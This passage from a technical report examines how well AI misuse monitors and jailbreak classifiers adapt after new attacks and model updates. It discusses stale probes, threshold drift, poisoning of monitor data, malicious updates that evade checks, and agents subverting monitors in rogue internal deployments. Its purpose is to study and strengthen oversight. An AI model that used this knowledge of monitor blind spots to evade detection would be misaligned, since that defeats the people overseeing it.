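SESG took 16 hours per update, or 24 with the extra reinforcement learning. Sangfor's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours per threat to do the same work by hand. The paper describes the new time as roughly a fifth of the old, but that ratio can hold only for the slowest manual updates, since 16 hours is 40% of the fastest.

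People spend about two hours on each automatic update. The 40 to 90 hours are elapsed time and include training runs, so subtracting two from them doesn't give the labour saved. The two hours also exclude the time Sangfor's staff had already spent labelling the pool of more than 100,000 requests from which SESG generates jailbreak examples. Another company would first have to build a similar pool.

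Staff had previously completed three or four updates a month. In two months, SESG completed updates for 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that generate the examples also handled poorly. All six threats in the table are among the 14 successes.

The reported times are measured from when staff confirm a threat, so they leave out the wait before anyone notices it and the release review. Suppose an attack circulates for 14 days before someone notices it, and the review takes two days. Replacing a 90-hour manual update with a 16-hour automatic one shortens the exposure window from about 19.8 days to 16.7. The update is more than five times as fast, but the attacker loses only about 16% of the available time. An evaluator should therefore report the time for each stage.

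### When the monitored model changes

A monitor can also get worse when neither it nor the attacks have changed. Updating the model that a probe reads can change the activations that the same text produces, while the probe still applies weights fitted to the old activations.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested this with linear probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each probe detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or requests that a model should refuse. Duan froze the probes, changed the underlying models in twelve ways, and counted a "big drop" whenever AUROC fell by at least 0.05. This gave 2,520 comparisons across layers, training samples and updates.

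Quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely, caused a big drop in probe performance in only 0.8% to 3.3% of comparisons, depending on the method. Fine-tuning the model caused a big drop in 43% to 54% of comparisons, and in about one case in seven the AUROC ended below 0.70. Fine-tuning deliberately changes the model's behaviour, which compression aims to preserve.

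Big drops occurred in 30% of comparisons overall, but the rate was 57% for the personal-information probes and 8% for the refusal probes. An operator of a personal-information monitor who relied on the overall rate would underestimate the risk of a big drop by almost half.

New probes trained on the updated activations regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the useful information was still there. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, learns a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the result. This repaired all 111 stale probes in a targeted test, but the standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or reached an AUROC above 0.70. The study also covered only two models and one type of probe, which is too few to estimate how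 often a given product's monitor would fail.

AUROC can miss a change in the false-positive rate, which is the damage an operator would notice first. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate and kept them fixed while the underlying model changed. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes would have counted as stale by Duan's criteria.

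The largest increase in false positives, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. After the same change, a probe on a different layer flagged 48% of borderline harmless prompts, up from 5.3%. In another Mistral update, the scores moved the other way, and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

The scores had mostly just shifted along the scale, so a new threshold could fix the problem. Shire and Kim reset the threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model, which required no new labels. In the nine comparisons where they tested this, the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target, or between 0.98% and 1.02% for a 1% target. Some loss of detection could remain, though. After the large Mistral change, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the corrected threshold, compared with 40% before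 the update.

The mapping repair didn't remove the need to reset the threshold. With one common way of fitting the map, the false-positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. An operator should therefore reset the threshold after any change to the monitored model, even if AUROC looks fine or a repair has restored it.

### Probes that carry over to a new model

Replacing the model entirely is harder, because the new activations may not even have the same length. In October 2026, two researchers at Qualcomm proposed a way to reuse the probe. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by how closely it resembles a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. The resemblance is the angle

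θ = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

where u holds the model's activations for the text, from all layers, and v holds the same for an anchor. With 300 anchors, every model turns a text into 300 angles, whatever the length of its activations. The researchers train a probe on one model's angles and apply it to another's. The only preparation is to run the anchors through the new model, which requires no labels.

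On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUROC above chance achieved by probes trained directly on the model being tested. Results were weaker for safety monitoring than for most other tasks. On two collections of prompts, probes that predicted whether a model's reply was unsafe had AUROCs of 0.864 and 0.836 after transfer, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for probes trained directly on the model. On model families outside the original group, the AUROC ranged from 0.575, which is close to chance, to 0.876.

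In a related safety test, transfer reduced detection at a fixed false-positive rate more than it reduced AUROC. AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.840, while detection at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 82% to 61%. The drop in detection could be even larger at a 1% false-positive rate.

The same design helps with smaller changes. After fine-tuning, the probe's AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.042 on the 3-billion one. Bakker and Louizos report that the AUROC of ordinary probes fell further. A portable probe could reduce the work of changing models, or at least serve while the operator collects labels for a new probe. It would still need a new threshold and a test on the new model before use.

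### Keeping the tests out of reach

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that a small share of planted examples can corrupt a monitor that learns automatically from new attacks. Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat, partly to make such corruption harder. The operator should also test every update on a protected set of prompts that live traffic can't reach and that the update procedure never trains on.

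The protected set should contain attacks from every old family as well as ordinary and borderline harmless requests. The harmless prompts used to set the threshold need the same protection, because Shire and Kim found that tampering with a small share of them can make the new threshold nearly useless. They also simulated a malicious update to the monitored model that reduced detection in one category of harm. Neither AUROC nor a check based only on harmless prompts revealed the drop, but a separate test on labelled harmful prompts from each category did.

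## Reporting both results and choosing between monitors

These tests may give an evaluator hundreds of numbers. The ones that matter most for the operator's choice of monitor fit on one page, with detection results in one block and adaptation results in another.

### A one-page report

The report below covers two invented jailbreak classifiers, A and B, that each come with an update service. The evaluator ran both on the same attacks, with the false-positive rate capped at 1%. Before the test, the evaluator decided to call them tied if the whole interval for the difference in average detection lay within three percentage points of zero. The numbers in parentheses are 95% intervals.

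| Detection, as shipped | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests flagged (of 10,000) | 1.0% (0.8–1.2%) | 0.9% (0.7–1.1%) |
| Borderline harmless requests flagged (of 1,000) | 12% (10–14%) | 11% (9–13%) |
| Role-play attacks caught (of 1,000) | 94% (92–95%) | 95% (93–96%) |
| Translated attacks caught (of 1,000) | 90% (88–92%) | 90% (88–92%) |
| Split requests caught (of 1,000) | 86% (84–88%) | 85% (83–87%) |
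| Average of the three families | 90% | 90% |

A caught and B missed 4% of the attacks, and the reverse was true for another 4%. The interval for the difference in averages therefore runs from about −1 to +1 points, which is narrow enough to call a tie.

The adaptation block covers requests in a cipher, a family that was new to both monitors. After each update, the evaluator reset the threshold to keep the same 1% budget. In this block, the results in parentheses are the second-worst from ten random draws of examples.

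| Adaptation to ciphered requests | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before the update | 10% | 10% |
| Caught after 1 example | 22% (13%) | 58% (31%) |
| Caught after 5 examples | 41% (30%) | 84% (76%) |
| Caught after 25 examples | 60% (54%) | 95% (92%) |
| Variants caught, before the update and after 25 examples | 10%, 35% | 10%, 78% |
| Time to notice the attack | 21 days | 9 hours |
| Time from noticing to deployment | 9 days | 15 hours |
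| Largest loss on a known family | none | 2 points (role-play) |
| Borderline harmless requests flagged after the update | 12% | 13% |
| Staff time | 30 hours | 6 hours |
| Update procedure | Refits the last step on observed examples; monthly release | Fine-tunes all weights on observed, generated and old attacks; release as soon as tests pass |

With the same 25 examples, the monitors are 35 points apart. The times differ even more, because A's vendor waits for customers to complain, while B's vendor reads a sample of unflagged traffic every day. Those two rows describe the service as much as the classifier, which is appropriate because the operator is choosing both.

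Testing one new family is not enough to support a general claim about adaptation. An evaluator who tests eight can report the median and range, and attach the results for each family separately.

Companies already publish some of these figures. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Anthropic that asks Claude to assess each conversation right after it responds. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5's assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. But these percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so an attack that evades both doesn't count as a miss.

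Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods had not identified. This is relevant to how long it takes to notice an attack, but an operator would need that time in hours or days.

### Counting missed attacks

To choose between A and B, the operator can estimate how many attacks each would let through. Suppose attackers use a new technique r times a day for H days. The monitor catches a share q₀ of these attacks during the exposure window, which lasts T days, and a share q₁ after the update. The number of missed attacks is

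misses = r[T(1 − q₀) + (H − T)(1 − q₁)]

Now add a third monitor, C. It ties with the others on the known families and catches 60% of ciphered requests as shipped, but it never receives an update. With 100 attacks a day for 90 days, the results are:

| Monitor | q₀ | T | q₁ | Missed on the first day | Missed in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30 days | 60% | 90 | 5,100 |
| B | 10% | 1 day | 95% | 90 | 535 |
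| C | 60% | no update | 60% | 40 | 3,600 |

For B, the sum is 100 × (1 × 0.90 + 89 × 0.05) = 535. B's total drops below C's during the third day and stays there. A's total always stays above C's, because A's update only raises its detection rate to the rate C had from the start.

B would still be the better choice with a much slower update. It misses fewer attacks than C as long as

T < H(q₁ − q_C) / (q₁ − q₀)

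where q_C is C's constant detection rate. Here the limit is 90 × 0.35/0.85, or about 37 days. If the operator's own release review added two weeks to B's exposure window, B would miss 1,725 attacks, still fewer than half as many as C.

These totals assume that attackers keep using the same cipher after the update. A more cautious operator can assume that attackers switch to variants on the day of the update, and set q₁ to the detection rate on variants. Monitor A then misses 6,600 attacks and monitor B misses about 2,050. Monitor C still misses 3,600 if it also catches 60% of the variants.

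The total should also include misses from lost retention. B's update lowered detection of role-play attacks by two percentage points. At 200 role-play attacks a day, that adds 200 × 89 × 0.02, or about 360 misses, over the remaining 89 days. These misses don't change the ranking here, but they could if the loss were larger or the old attacks were far more common than the new one.

### Weighing adaptation by the harm before repair

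Dividing the misses by the total number of attacks, rH, gives the share missed. The rest is the average detection rate over the whole period:

average detection = wq₀ + (1 − w)q₁, with w = T/H

The weight w is the fraction of the period that passes before the update. It is 1/3 for A and 1/90 for B, so B's detection rate before the update hardly matters.

Taking a plain average of the two rates is the same as setting w = 1/2, which means the update arrives exactly halfway through. The averages are 60% for C, 52.5% for B and 35% for A, so C ranks above B even though C would miss almost seven times as many attacks.

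Setting w to T/H also assumes that every missed attack does the same harm. If some do more harm than others, w should be the share of the possible harm that can occur before the repair. A campaign of scam messages does its harm gradually, so T/H is about right. If the first successful attack can copy an entire customer database, nearly all the harm comes before the repair and w is close to 1. B is better than C only when w is below about 41%.

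If a single miss is disastrous, the operator should choose C, which has a 60% chance of stopping the first attack, compared with 10% for B. But at 100 attempts a day, C is also inadequate, because its chance of stopping all of the first ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The operator would then need another safeguard, such as human approval before the model can act.

Detection as shipped is enough on its own when no update can arrive in time to help. This happens when T is at least as long as H, for example when a campaign lasts a weekend and the vendor releases updates monthly. Detection as shipped is also enough when w is close to 1, for the reason above.

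The estimated number of misses, also a single number, is a fair basis for a decision if misses are about equally harmful and the operator knows roughly what r, H and T will be. A vendor usually doesn't know these values for each customer, so it should publish the separate rates and let operators calculate the estimate.

### What existing frameworks ask for

Four published frameworks cover parts of the report. GovAI made five recommendations on offline monitoring, in which monitors and people review the work of a company's internal AI agents after the agents have acted. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) proposed six claims that outside evaluators could test while working inside a developer. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), set out five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse. *ACEA*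 (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) introduced an arena where an attacker and a defender face each other over many rounds and both can learn.

| Framework | Detection | Adaptation | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's five recommendations | Share of output monitored; share of test attacks that reach reviewers; share of those that reviewers escalate | Time from attack to detection | Time to repair the monitor, and its performance afterwards |
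| monika_j and Hobbhahn's claims on coverage, capability and trust | Whether monitors are in place everywhere, would detect a rogue deployment, and are trusted | No measurement of repair | Containment |
| AISI's five steps | Evidence that safeguards meet stated requirements | A plan for maintenance and regular reassessment | Speed and cost of repair |
| ACEA | Share of rounds in which the attack fails | Change from early to late rounds | Harmless traffic, labour, retraining |

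GovAI's recommendations would give the operator a more realistic detection rate to put into the formula. Suppose a company monitors 80% of its agents' output, its monitoring system sends 90% of the attacks in that output to a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 90% of those. If attacks are equally common in the unmonitored output, about 65% of all attacks (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9) lead to a response. If the company published only the monitoring system's rate, it would appear to catch 90%.

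The time from attack to detection is part of the exposure window, and GovAI is right to want it in public reports. But an attack that the monitor misses has no detection time until somebody finds it another way. A company could truthfully report an average delay of one hour while another attack went unnoticed for months. Reports would be more useful if they gave the delay for every test attack and listed those still undetected when the test ended.

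GovAI also criticises a figure from OpenAI, whose monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This result is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The figure has the same limitation as the 78% for self-assessment, because in both cases misses are defined by a reference that may leave out some attacks.

The capability claim by monika_j and Hobbhahn is that monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, meaning an agent that runs inside the developer's systems but outside the developer's control. They set aside sandboxes and other containment, and ask whether anyone would notice an agent subverting its monitor and whether the developer would disclose the incident appropriately.

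A test of that claim applies only to the monitor in use at the time, so it should be repeated after a major update. A developer could also make a claim about adaptation, such as "Within seven days of the first use of a new attack, we will deploy an update that catches 80% of it at our usual false-positive rate." One late update would disprove it. Such a claim fits the design in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

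AISI's steps come closest to treating adaptation as a requirement:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use, including "maintenance safeguards" that keep the others effective over time.
3. It gathers evidence that they work, for example from red-teaming, in which testers try to break them.
4. It plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks may weaken the safeguards.
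5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify confidence that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so.

None of the steps in AISI's summary includes measuring how quickly or fully a safeguard recovers. A developer could plan to test its monitor every three months and still need two months for each repair. The fifth step depends on future performance, and the adaptation block would provide direct evidence of that performance. The same evidence could support a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), like the example for misuse safeguards in AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

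### What an arena can measure

ACEA is the only one of the four that runs attacks and defences itself. In each round, an attacker sends a prompt to a chatbot that holds invented secrets, and a defender may block or rewrite the prompt, filter the reply, or do both. A language model judges the result unless agreed evidence, such as a leaked secret, decides it. Between rounds, the arena can send both sides hints about what has worked. The hints don't change any model's weights, so only participants that read them can learn from them.

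This design mainly measures how well a defence holds up against an attacker who keeps trying. Its headline rates are averages over all rounds, so they don't show whether a defender adapts. A defender that stops 40% of attacks in the first half of the rounds and 80% in the second has the same average as one that stops 60% throughout.

Comparing early rounds with late ones would reveal the difference, but Shen and colleagues call this a coarse signal. In a thirty-round battle with success rates around 50%, the 95% interval for the change between halves is about ±36 percentage points. Three thirty-round runs of the same pairing had attack success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%.

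Because both sides can learn, an unchanged success rate may also mean that attacker and defender improved equally. An evaluator could measure each side's improvement separately by saving the hints from different points in the battle, then testing the late defender against the early attacker and the early defender against the late attacker.

A report on a monitor should give the monitor's own detection rate separately from the refusals of the model behind it. In one thirty-round ACEA run, a very simple defence had a defence rate of 100% although it had blocked nothing, because the chatbot refused every attack by itself. ACEA therefore also reports an "attributed" rate, which counts only the rounds in which the defence blocked or filtered something, and this was 0%. With the weakest defence, attackers succeeded in none of 30 rounds against one chatbot and in 70% against another.

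Every round in the arena begins with an attack, so an operator would need to add harmless requests before using its scores to choose a monitor.

### Objections to reporting two measures

Reporting two measures lets vendors quote only the more flattering one. A's vendor could advertise that A catches 94% of role-play attacks and leave out the 30-day exposure window. B's vendor could advertise 95% detection of a new attack and leave out that B caught 10% on the first day. Testing more families makes this worse, because a vendor can quote the best result. If detection after an update varies between families with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of eight families will be about 21 points above the average.

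A single score doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to choose the weights, and the plain average above put C ahead of B. It's better to fix the families, the budget and the rows of the report before the test, then publish the whole report, including any rows the evaluator couldn't fill. Evaluators need permission to publish all of this. In a similar arrangement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let a team of outside evaluators publicly explain the conditions and limitations of the team's work.

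*Adaptation scores depend on which new attacks the evaluator chooses.* Griffin and colleagues found that detection scores also depend on the choice of attacks. The effect is probably larger for adaptation scores, since adaptation tests usually cover fewer attack families. A monitor may also learn one cipher quickly and another slowly.

An evaluator can limit the damage by publishing a rule for choosing the families, such as the eight techniques that users reported most often after both monitors were released, and then counting how many families each monitor wins. If the monitors were equally good and the families independent, one monitor or the other would win at least seven of the eight about 7% of the time. A 7–1 result is therefore suggestive, and an 8–0 result is fairly convincing. A 5–3 result would mean that the choice depends on which attacks the operator expects.

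The hardest objection to answer is that operators update their monitors differently from evaluators. An evaluator supplies 25 clean examples and tunes the training carefully, while an operator may have only three examples, one of them mislabeled, and may be slow to release the update. This difference can reverse the choice between monitors. If an operator could find only one ciphered request, B would reach 58% after its update and miss about 3,830 attacks over 90 days, compared with 3,600 for C.

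This is a reason to name the update procedure in the report and give results for several numbers of examples. The crossed design also helps, because a monitor that performs best under every tested procedure is a safer choice for an operator who uses a different one.

The operator can get more direct evidence from a drill. Someone outside the monitoring team adds a new attack family to a copy of live traffic without telling the team, then records when the team notices it and when an update is ready. The evaluator then tests that update on fresh attacks. A drill measures what the operator's own staff can do, including the delays that a laboratory test leaves out. But one drill is a small sample, and staff who expect a drill may be more alert than usual.

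Outside evaluators could observe real updates if they had access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that developers give independent evaluators access like an employee's, that assessments be continuous, and that detailed reports appear at least every three months. Internal agent monitoring is one of the three areas it recommends covering first.

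The Apollo Research pilot will put six evaluators inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models subvert their own alignment or the mechanisms that control them, and whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. With this access, they could also record how long it takes to repair a monitor each time one is updated, although this is not among the four areas they list. Sangfor dealt with 15 new threats to its guardrail in two months. If threats to agent monitors appeared even a quarter as often, a four-month stay would include seven or eight updates.
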